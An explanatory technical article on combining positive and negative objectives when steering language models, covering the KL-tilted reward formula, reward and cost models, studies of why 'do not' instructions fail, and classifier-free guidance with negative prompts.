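# Combining positive and negative objectives in language model decoding and reward weighting

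## What does it mean to steer a language model toward one goal and away from another?

Steering a language model means changing which texts it is likely to produce. Developers who steer a model usually want more of one quality, such as helpfulness, and less of another, such as dangerous advice, toxic language or an unwelcome topic. The common way to combine these goals is to give each a weight and calculate a compromise. Researchers apply the weights to the probabilities of single words while a model writes, and to the scores from which a model learns during training. Most of these methods compute or approximate the same formula, although they come from different areas of the field and look different.

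### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "so long and thanks for" and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". In the basic procedure for generating text, a program draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, without revising earlier choices. In the textbook's example, once "all" has been added, the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77.

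The pieces are called tokens. Each is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may be different tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that vocabularies have grown, from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 (2019) to 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

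For each token in the vocabulary, the model first computes an unnormalised score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, called the normaliser, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. A plain softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

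Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing, while a gap of 1 always makes one token e times as likely as the other. Subtracting from one token's logit therefore divides its odds against every other token. If a developer subtracts 2 from the first token's logit, those odds fall by a factor of about 7.4, and the probabilities become 24.5%, 66.5% and 9%. The third token's probability more than doubles, even though its logit hasn't changed, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

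Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which tends to produce repetitive text (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Sampling instead draws tokens at random, usually with a temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens more strongly, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Ji and colleagues show that temperature sampling maximises the average logit minus a penalty for lost randomness, and that greedy decoding is the case where the penalty is zero. Steering toward one goal and away from another is the same kind of optimisation problem, with different scores and a different penalty.

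### Rewards and penalties

A logit reflects how well a token continues the text, not how good the text is. To judge quality, developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a complete reply and returns one number. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until the difference between its scores for the two replies predicts their choice. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a reply that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Only the difference between scores affects these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

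A penalty can be learned the same way as a reward, by training a model to score the unwanted quality. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, an early and influential version. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to make highly rewarded replies more likely.) They asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings, with an extra term that set the cost model's zero at the border between safe and unsafe. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, so a single ranking would have forced the crowdworkers to decide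 which quality mattered more.

Penalties can come from sources other than human rankings. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) combines differently prompted models, other language models and classifiers in one expression. A positive weight moves the output toward an attribute, and a negative weight moves it away.

### The formula behind most of the methods

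Let y stand for a complete reply, r₊(y) for its wanted score and r₋(y) for its unwanted score. The penalty weight λ (lambda) fixes how much one unit of the unwanted quality counts against one unit of the wanted one. The net score of a reply is then

s(y) = r₊(y) − λ r₋(y).

Maximising the net score alone would lead the model to produce the top-scoring reply every time, including replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore charge for distance from the reference model p0, the model as it was before steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the reason: near the reference model, the language is known to be reasonable and the reward model is judging the kind of text it learned from. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a candidate distribution q over replies it is

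KL(q‖p0) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all replies. It is zero when q and p0 agree everywhere, and it grows as q puts probability on replies that p0 rarely produces. The KL coefficient β (beta) is the price per unit of this distance. The whole problem is to choose the q that maximises

(average of s(y) under q) − β KL(q‖p0).

The answer is the tilted distribution:

p(y) = p0(y) exp( (r₊(y) − λ r₋(y)) / β ) / Z.

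Here Z is the normaliser, the sum of p0(y) exp(s(y)/β) over all replies. The proof takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the answer and rearranging gives

s(y) = β log( p(y) / p0(y) ) + β log Z.

Putting this in place of s(y) in the objective makes the terms with p0 cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(q‖p).

The first term is the same for every q. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals p, so the tilted distribution is the single best choice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a reward and a cost, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has the same proof for a single score. The last line of the derivation also turns reward training into imitation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the reward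 with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence to the tilted distribution, so training and decoding can share the same target.

The logarithm of the formula is log p0(y) + r₊(y)/β − λ r₋(y)/β − C, where C is a constant. This is why so many steering methods add and subtract logits.

λ sets the relative weight of the two goals and so determines which replies score well, while β controls how far the model may move from the reference model p0 to favor those replies. As β shrinks toward zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that p0 can already produce, and as β grows, the output returns to p0. Because the formula multiplies p0's probabilities, a reply with zero probability under p0 stays at zero whatever the weights. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), varying β across its full range traces the best attainable trade-off between reward and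 distance from the reference model. That paper and *How to post-train on a surrogate* multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so in both papers a larger β means stronger steering.

The practical obstacle is computing Z, the sum of the weights of all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible replies of a hundred tokens, which is too many to sum over. Every practical method therefore avoids computing Z directly, either by training, by scoring a sample of replies or by working on one token at a time.

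### An example with three replies

The sum is easy to compute with only three possible replies. Suppose a user asks a risky question, and the reference model gives a helpful but harmful reply 50% of the time, a helpful and harmless one 30% of the time, and an evasive one 20% of the time. The evasive reply scores zero on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues noted a real example of this kind of reply, a refusal that counts as safe but does not help. With β = 1, the formula gives the following shares.

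| Reply | p0 | r₊ | r₋ | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 50% | 1 | 1 | 57% | 33% | 15% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Helpful and harmless | 30% | 1 | 0 | 34% | 54% | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasive | 20% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 13% | 17% | 18% | 20% |

At λ = 1 the net scores are 0, 1 and 0. The middle reply's weight becomes 0.3 × e, or about 0.82, and the other two keep 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.52 gives probabilities of 33%, 54% and 13%. The best reply does not get all the probability because the KL penalty grows as the distribution moves away from the original model. Always giving the best reply would have a net score of 1 and a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20. With this penalty, that is worse than leaving the model unchanged, which totals 0.30, while the tilted distribution totals 0.42.

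Raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts the probability of the harmful reply from 33% to 6%. It also raises the probability of the evasive reply from 13% to 18%, although nothing rewards evasion. This happens because the two harmless replies gain the probability that the harmful one loses, in proportion to what they already had, so the ratio between them stays at about four to one for every value of λ. Raising λ therefore doesn't favor the good harmless reply over the evasive one, but lowering β does, because it magnifies the wanted score as well as the penalty. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the good reply has a probability of 76%, the harmful reply 17% and the evasive reply 7%, which is more harm but far less evasion than at λ = 3.

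The table also shows that doubling a weight rarely doubles its effect. Raising λ from 1 to 2 cuts the share of harmful replies by 18 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 6 cuts the share by only 6 points. Chittepu and colleagues derive the general rule that, as λ rises, the average unwanted score falls at a rate equal to the score's variance across the steered model's replies, divided by β. When nearly all replies are harmless, that variance is close to zero, so raising λ further has little effect.

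Their measurements on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, follow the same curve. They sampled 20 replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest net score, which approximates sampling from the tilted distribution. They set a limit on the average cost and searched for the λ that met it, where λ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost. A weight of 0.27 brought the average cost to −3.89 (lower is safer), 0.61 brought it to −4.13, and 1.66 to −4.38. Reaching −4.52 took a weight of 17.4, and no weight could reach −5. These weights do not apply to another pair of scoring models because λ depends on the units of both scores, which is one reason developers often normalise the scores.

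### Where a developer can combine the two goals

The simplest way to steer a model is to state both goals in ordinary words in the system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. However, a prompt has no setting for how strongly each goal applies, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that an instruction such as "do not mention cats" may make the model more likely to mention them.

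Steering can also act on the token probabilities. At each step, a program raises the logits of tokens that serve the wanted goal and lowers the logits of those that serve the unwanted one, without changing the model's parameters. A hard rule instead removes tokens or whole replies entirely. Ji and colleagues separate such rules from weighted terms in their framework because no score, however high, can restore a forbidden token. In the three-reply example, banning the harmful reply amounts to setting λ to infinity. This leaves 80% for the good reply and 20% for the evasive one, almost exactly the same split as at λ = 6.

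Developers can also combine the goals in the training reward. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method, which is to train one reward model for each objective and then train the language model on a weighted sum of their scores, using fixed weights and a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. People usually set the weights by hand, and the authors object that users often cannot tell what balance a given prompt calls for.

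Wherever the goals are combined, the same weight can change the output a lot at one point on the curve and very little at another. Whether the weight applies to a single token or a whole text matters just as much. The tilted distribution is exact for complete replies, but Chittepu and colleagues call its use on single tokens a heuristic, because the correct probability of the next token depends on every way the text might continue.

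## Why is it not enough to tell the model what to avoid?

Instructions such as "do not use the word X" often work, but not reliably. ChatGPT used to keep adding em dashes after users told it to stop, according to Engadget's report on OpenAI's fix, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes*.

An instruction to avoid a word affects that word's logit only indirectly, by adding tokens to the prompt from which the model computes its logits. How far the logit falls depends on what the model learned in training.

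### An experiment with forbidden words

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, uses a word that its prompt forbids. The 2,500 prompts each had one natural single-word answer and included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), everyday knowledge and surreal sentences. A second language model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts it answered with that word. One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word, and the other also told the model not to use the natural answer.

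Rana's "semantic pressure" is the probability that the model answers with the forbidden word when nothing forbids it:

pressure = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v).

The sum runs over the spellings v of the word, in upper or lower case and with or without a leading space. The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". Rana then sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and counted an answer as a violation if it contained the forbidden word.

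| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

The logistic curve that Rana fitted to these answers is

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × pressure)).

The curve gives a risk of 5% at a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1, so risk rises more than twice as much over the second half of the scale as over the first. The curve follows the averages of the five bands closely (R² = 0.93) but predicts single answers poorly (pseudo-R² = 0.165). Two prompts with the same pressure can have very different violation rates.

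This is a severe test because the answer must be one word, and often only the banned word is right, so an answer that obeys the ban has to be wrong or strange. A model that writes whole sentences can usually rephrase to avoid the word.

### Where the suppression fails

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if greedy decoding under the ban produced the forbidden word, which happened on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Where the pressure was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a prompt can fail only if the word stays probable.

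Rana used the logit lens to find where in the network the two groups diverge. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The logit lens turns the stream after any layer into probabilities, as if the model stopped there. In both groups, the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21 and emerged in layers 22 to 27. On high-pressure prompts without the ban, the probability of the word's first token ended at 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes. With the ban, it rose to 0.86 in the failures, while in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

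These figures show that the effect of an instruction can vary widely. Going by the averages, the ban had the same effect as subtracting about 3.9 from the word's logit in the successes and 0.9 in the failures, although only the forbidden word differed between the instructions.

Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at one position. Under the ban, layer 27's feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

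Rana tested whether the late layers cause the difference by using activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state to see how the output changes. For 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana ran the version with the ban but swapped in the residual stream from the version without it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Swaps at layers 0 to 17 changed the banned word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, a swap at layer 26 raised it by 0.24 and a swap at layer 27 by 0.38. Layer 27 is the final layer, so replacing the stream there always restores the prediction made without the ban. The result at layer 26 and the negligible effect before layer 18 are better evidence that the suppression happens in the late layers.

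In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which implies that the ban had raised it. However, Rana used 50 prompts from each pressure band for this test, whereas 438 of the 624 failures came from the top band, where the ban lowered the probability on average. The patching also shows where the failure occurs, but not why suppression is weaker on some prompts than on others.

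### Does naming a word prime the model to say it?

A popular explanation is that banning a word primes the model to produce it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Rana looked for two signs of this priming and counted them in successes as well as failures. An earlier version of the paper had sorted failures into types without comparing them with successes, and Rana reran every experiment to correct this and other errors.

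The first sign was that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". This was true in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it does little to explain the failures. The second sign was that the instruction raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. By those rates, about 41% of the prompts on which the instruction raised the probability ended in failure, against 22% of the rest. Priming is therefore a real risk, but it does not account for most failures. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but the model still produced the word, and in the remaining 33% the instruction barely changed it.

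Priming was most visible where failure was rare. In the 62 failures with a pressure below 0.2, the ban raised the banned word's probability by 0.41 on average. Rana suggests not naming the word, for example by forbidding all cities instead of Paris, but did not test this.

Results from one 7-billion-parameter model show that such failures can be traced to a cause and that a plausible sign of priming can be uninformative, but they don't establish how often other models fail. Larger models, or models trained differently, may apply the ban in other layers or more reliably.

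Evidence from other models is mixed. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) found that OpenHermes models told to avoid a topic raised it marginally more often, before further training addressed the problem. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues told nine open models "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. They report a rebound in that probability in most of the models, with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as the exception. But their main measure uses the word's probability after the same ban and the longest filler text as its baseline, so a rebound may show only that a word is more probable soon after it is named. Several of the models, including GPT-2, also had no training in following instructions.

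*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) makes a more direct comparison using Llama-3.1-8B. The model named a concept in 10% of replies when the prompt did not mention it, in 48% when the prompt asked for it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal numbers could still detect the forbidden concept, more strongly than when the prompt left it out but less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. The replies also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. Banning a word thus leaves much of the subject in place, which may or may not be what the developer wanted.

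### The same answer to the opposite question

Models also fail when the prompt never names the word to avoid. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They drew the questions from six benchmarks of facts, logical reasoning and images. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The prompt did not contain "Madrid", so naming it cannot have caused these errors. The questions are odd, and a model may treat some of them as typos, so the rates probably overstate how often negation fails in ordinary requests.

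The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer, which matches Rana's finding about pressure. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause in four open models. In successful cases, the word "not" weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that indicate the kind of answer required, such as a city. Some feed-forward neurons then raised the logit of a high-scoring candidate of that kind, such as Paris. Nothing in this process reliably checks whether that candidate is the answer the question excludes, so a model is especially likely to fail when it is.

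The same changes occurred in failures but were too small. In one attention head of Gemma 3-12B, attention to the tokens that point to the answer fell from 36% to 9% in successes, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced the share of failed cases that still gave the original answer from 100% to 59%.

Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), enlarges the change that the model already makes. If L stands for the logits after the ordinary question and L′ for those after the negated one, the training target is

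L + k(L′ − L).

With k = 1, this is the model's existing response to "not". ALiT picks the smallest k, starting from 1, at which some other token beats the original answer by a required margin. The margin grows with the model's confidence in that answer. The model is then trained to match the target on negated questions, while a penalty keeps its answers to ordinary questions stable.

Training Gemma 3-12B with ALiT on one benchmark raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Average performance on general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Other training methods also changed the answers, but with worse side effects. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, left only 43% of the changed answers in the right category on the training benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model repeat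 a few stock answers. ALiT had little effect when the original answer was also the model's top answer under negation, raising the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%.

### How the wording changes compliance

If an instruction works only through how the network processes its tokens, two sentences with the same meaning can have different effects. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* by requiring answers of exactly N words, a rule that a program can check. They used 100 tasks and thirteen models, and report these averages for eleven of the models.

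| Wording of the rule | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

In a second round, "Use no word count except N" did even worse, with 18.7% compliance against 49.2% for the plain positive wording. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place among the models to fifth with that wording. Wording that people would misunderstand does not explain such gaps. Five people all agreed that another exclusion wording required exactly N words, yet it lowered compliance by 12 points.

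The double negative in the table did as well as the positive form, which suggests that negative words alone don't cause the lower scores. Zhan and colleagues also tried a positive sentence that put the number at the end. Across nine models, it reached 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the original and 33.8% for the "avoid any number other than" form, so length and word order matter too. When the task was to produce a data file with exactly the required fields, the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive one.

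Even so, a prohibition is at a disadvantage to a positive instruction because it rules out one option without proposing another. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 with assigned personalities, which also affected unrelated choices. Instructions that gave the model a default to follow limited this spillover better than a bare prohibition did. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, likewise recommends asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding markdown. It also advises giving the reason for a ban, for instance that a speech program will read the text aloud and cannot pronounce an ellipsis. But the guide's own sample prompt against excessive formatting contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER", so it does not treat positive phrasing as a strict rule.

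The effect of a ban also depends on what it covers. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied a companion chatbot whose prompt banned poetic language and listed words to avoid. Those words became 9 to 15 times rarer per character than in text written without the ban. However, ellipses, which the prompt also banned, still appeared in 13% of the bot's replies to users, and much of the poetic style survived in words the list had missed.

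### Do stronger models still fail?

Yoon and colleagues found that larger versions of Gemma 3 were less likely to give the same answer after a question was negated. The version with 4 billion parameters did so in 61% of cases, the one with 12 billion in 53% and the one with 27 billion in 37%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that earlier tests, published in 2023, found larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, though training on instructions helped.

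More recent commercial models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, both more often than the largest Gemma. Commercial models did clearly better in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a study of ethical judgments, where open models disagreed with the statement "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, far more often than commercial ones. Following several rules at once is still hard even for strong models. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, satisfied seven simultaneous rules less than half the time.

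Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can make a larger difference. In the Taboo games of *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with word bans from 72% to 97%. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) used translation prompts that gave an unusual meaning for a word, and one version told the model to ignore that meaning. Given that version, GPT-5.5 still used the meaning in 29% of cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning.

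The same change had the opposite effect on two smaller models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used the supplied meaning in 98.6% of all cases and Qwen3-32B in 99.6%, even though one prompt in five said to ignore it. Both models must therefore have failed to follow that instruction more than nine times out of ten. Extra reasoning seems to strengthen the effect of whichever instruction the model prioritizes, which may not be the prohibition.

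Developers of leading models still use prohibitions, at least as a stopgap. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with these creatures higher. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. To fix the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

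## How does guidance weigh a wanted prompt against an unwanted one?

A "do not" instruction lowers an unwanted word's logit by an amount that depends on the model's training and that the user cannot adjust. Classifier-free guidance lets the user adjust this amount. A program runs the same model under two prompts, one for the wanted text and a negative prompt for the unwanted text. It then moves the output away from the negative prompt's prediction, toward the wanted prompt's prediction and past it. The negative prompt doesn't need the word "not", because the program subtracts that prompt's effect.

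Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, illustrate this with a request for a very short description of a dragon. The ordinary reply included the words "capable of flight". With "Describe its flying ability" as the negative prompt, the reply omitted those words but still mentioned the dragon's wings.

### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Guidance began in image generators, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. A good continuation w of a prompt c should be plausible as text, which P(w) measures, and it should fit the prompt. One measure of fit is how strongly the continuation points back to its prompt, P(c|w). The guidance weight γ (gamma) sets how much the fit counts:

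p̂(w) ∝ P(w) × P(c|w)^γ.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the normaliser. Earlier image systems trained a separate classifier to estimate P(c|w). Bayes' rule makes the classifier unnecessary, which explains the method's name:

P(c|w) = P(w|c) × P(c) / P(w).

P(c) is the same for every continuation, so the normaliser absorbs it. Substituting the rest gives

p̂(w) ∝ P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1),

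or, in logarithms and up to a constant,

log p̂(w) = log P(w) + γ (log P(w|c) − log P(w)).

At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 the model behaves as usual, and above 1 the output moves further in the direction in which the prompt had already moved it. The starting point does not have to be the prediction without a prompt. Sanchez and colleagues replace it with the prediction under any text they want to move away from, which gives the form with a negative prompt:

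log p̂ = log p_neg + γ (log p_pos − log p_neg).

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) considers a negative prompt that repeats a question and asks for a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p_pos/p_neg is then proportional to the odds, by the model's own estimate, that a reply is correct. Guidance multiplies the ordinary prediction by those odds raised to the power γ − 1, so its quality is limited by how well the model predicts wrong answers.

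The formula is a case of the tilted distribution, with the ordinary prediction p_pos as the reference model, log(p_pos/p_neg) as the score, and 1/(γ − 1) as the KL coefficient β. A γ of 2 corresponds to β = 1, and a γ of 3 to β = 0.5. The wanted log-probability has weight γ and the unwanted one has weight γ − 1. Because γ sets both weights, a developer cannot penalize the unwanted prompt more strongly without also giving the wanted prompt more weight.

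### The steps at each token

To write one token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the positive prompt plus the reply so far and records every token's log-probability.
2. It runs the same model on the negative prompt plus the same reply so far.
3. It subtracts the second set of numbers from the first, multiplies the differences by γ and adds them to the second set.
4. It applies the softmax to the results.
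5. It draws a token and appends it to both texts.

Raw logits work as well as log-probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant that the softmax removes. This procedure approximates the formula for whole texts because it rescales at every token.

Guidance takes two passes through the network for each token, and the program must also store intermediate results for both prompts. Sanchez and colleagues therefore compared guidance with an unguided model of twice the size. The two did not differ significantly on five of nine benchmarks, guidance did better on two, and the larger model did better on the other two. Guidance needs less memory for parameters because it uses the smaller model.

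Guidance can more than double the running time. Yang and colleagues timed Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, on five benchmarks. It took 4,547 seconds without guidance and 12,411 seconds with it. Longer replies may explain part of the increase, since Yang and colleagues also found a case in which guidance at every token caused the model to repeatedly make claims and retract them.

### How a rare token can take over

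A three-token vocabulary can show what the weight does. Suppose the positive prompt gives a wanted token a probability of 60%, an unwanted token 39% and a stray token 1%, while the negative prompt gives them 30%, 69.99% and 0.01%.

| Token | p_neg | p_pos | p_pos / p_neg | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 30% | 60% | 2 | 68% | 50% | 2% |
| Unwanted | 69.99% | 39% | 0.56 | 23% | 9% | 0.1% |
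| Stray | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 8% | 41% | 98% |

At γ = 2, each token's weight is p_pos² / p_neg, which is 1.2 for the wanted token, 0.217 for the unwanted one and 1 for the stray one. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.417 gives the shares in the table. The unwanted token's share falls with each increase in γ, as intended. But the wanted token's share rises only at first, and by γ = 3 the model almost always writes the stray token, which was rare under both prompts.

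Raising γ by 1 multiplies each token's weight by its ratio p_pos/p_neg. The stray token's ratio is 50 times the wanted token's, so each unit of γ multiplies its odds relative to the wanted token by 50. The formula does not account for how small the two probabilities are, and small errors in tiny probabilities produce large errors in their ratio. If the negative prompt had given the stray token 0.1% instead of 0.01%, its share at γ = 3 would be 28% instead of 98%.

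Real models show the same problem. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) report that strong settings of *PREADD*, a method built on the same formula, tend to produce degenerate text because they raise the logits of "nonsensical" tokens. Such tokens appear in an example from Sanchez and colleagues, who ranked the vocabulary by how much the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" raised each token. At one step, the top five included "swoop" but also the fragments "ukong" and "acles". These fragments do no harm while their probabilities are tiny, but raising γ multiplies those probabilities by the largest factors.

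The usual remedy is to apply a plausibility cutoff before the subtraction, discarding tokens that are improbable under the positive prompt. With the stray token removed, the wanted token has a 95% probability at γ = 3.

### The first tests on text

Sanchez and colleagues first tested guidance on standard benchmarks, using GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models from 2019 to 2023. They set γ to 1.5 and used only the last token of the prompt as the negative prompt, so guidance amplified the effect of the rest of the prompt. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, all 15 models improved. LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, all 15 models got worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

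They also tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs works. These are the results for CodeGen-350M, a small code model:

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
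| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

A little guidance slightly improved results when the model had a single attempt, but every guided setting did worse than no guidance when it had a hundred. On many tasks, the unguided model succeeded rarely and the guided model never did. Guidance concentrates probability on continuations that the prompt already makes likely, which helps when those are right but removes the chance of sampling a correct alternative when they are wrong.

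Guidance also narrowed the distribution on Falcon-7B. Across 32,902 prompts, it lowered the average entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the tokens, from 5.4 to 4.7. A lower temperature would also reduce entropy, but without reordering the tokens as guidance did. Only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of probability were the same with and without guidance.

The test closest to everyday use was a chatbot experiment with an explicit negative prompt. The default system prompt of GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot, included the instruction to "write an appropriate response". Sanchez and colleagues used this default as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive prompt, so the difference between the two predictions isolated the effect of the edit. They sampled 1,740 combinations of 25 system prompts and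 46 user prompts and generated two replies to each, one without guidance and one with a γ drawn at random from 1 to 6.

In 611 blind votes, people compared the two replies on how well they followed the system prompt and how well they answered the user. At γ = 3, they preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user, so guidance improved prompt-following without visibly reducing relevance. Relevance fell from γ = 4 onward. With about a hundred votes for each weight, the 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, which still leaves a clear preference for the guided reply on following the system prompt.

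A weight of 3 worked best for the chatbot but would have hurt results in the programming test, where 2 was already too high. Sanchez and colleagues warn that a γ that works well for one kind of task may work poorly for another.

### Pushing toward a description or away from it

Pei and colleagues compare the prediction for a text with the prediction for the same text after an added prefix, and multiply the difference by a number α, which can be positive or negative. With α = 2, the prefix affects the output more strongly than it normally would. With α = −1, the output moves away from what the prefix describes. A negative α is equivalent to guidance with the prefix as the negative prompt and γ = 1 − α, so α = −1 corresponds to γ = 2.

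One experiment used OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022 that was not trained to follow instructions. The model continued 1,000 highly toxic prompts, and the prefix described the following text as containing stereotypes, threats or profanity. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations at 0.375 without intervention and 0.299 with α = −1. An ordinary prompt that described the text as not containing these things raised the score to 0.441. GPT-J-6B showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.301, 0.269 and 0.332.

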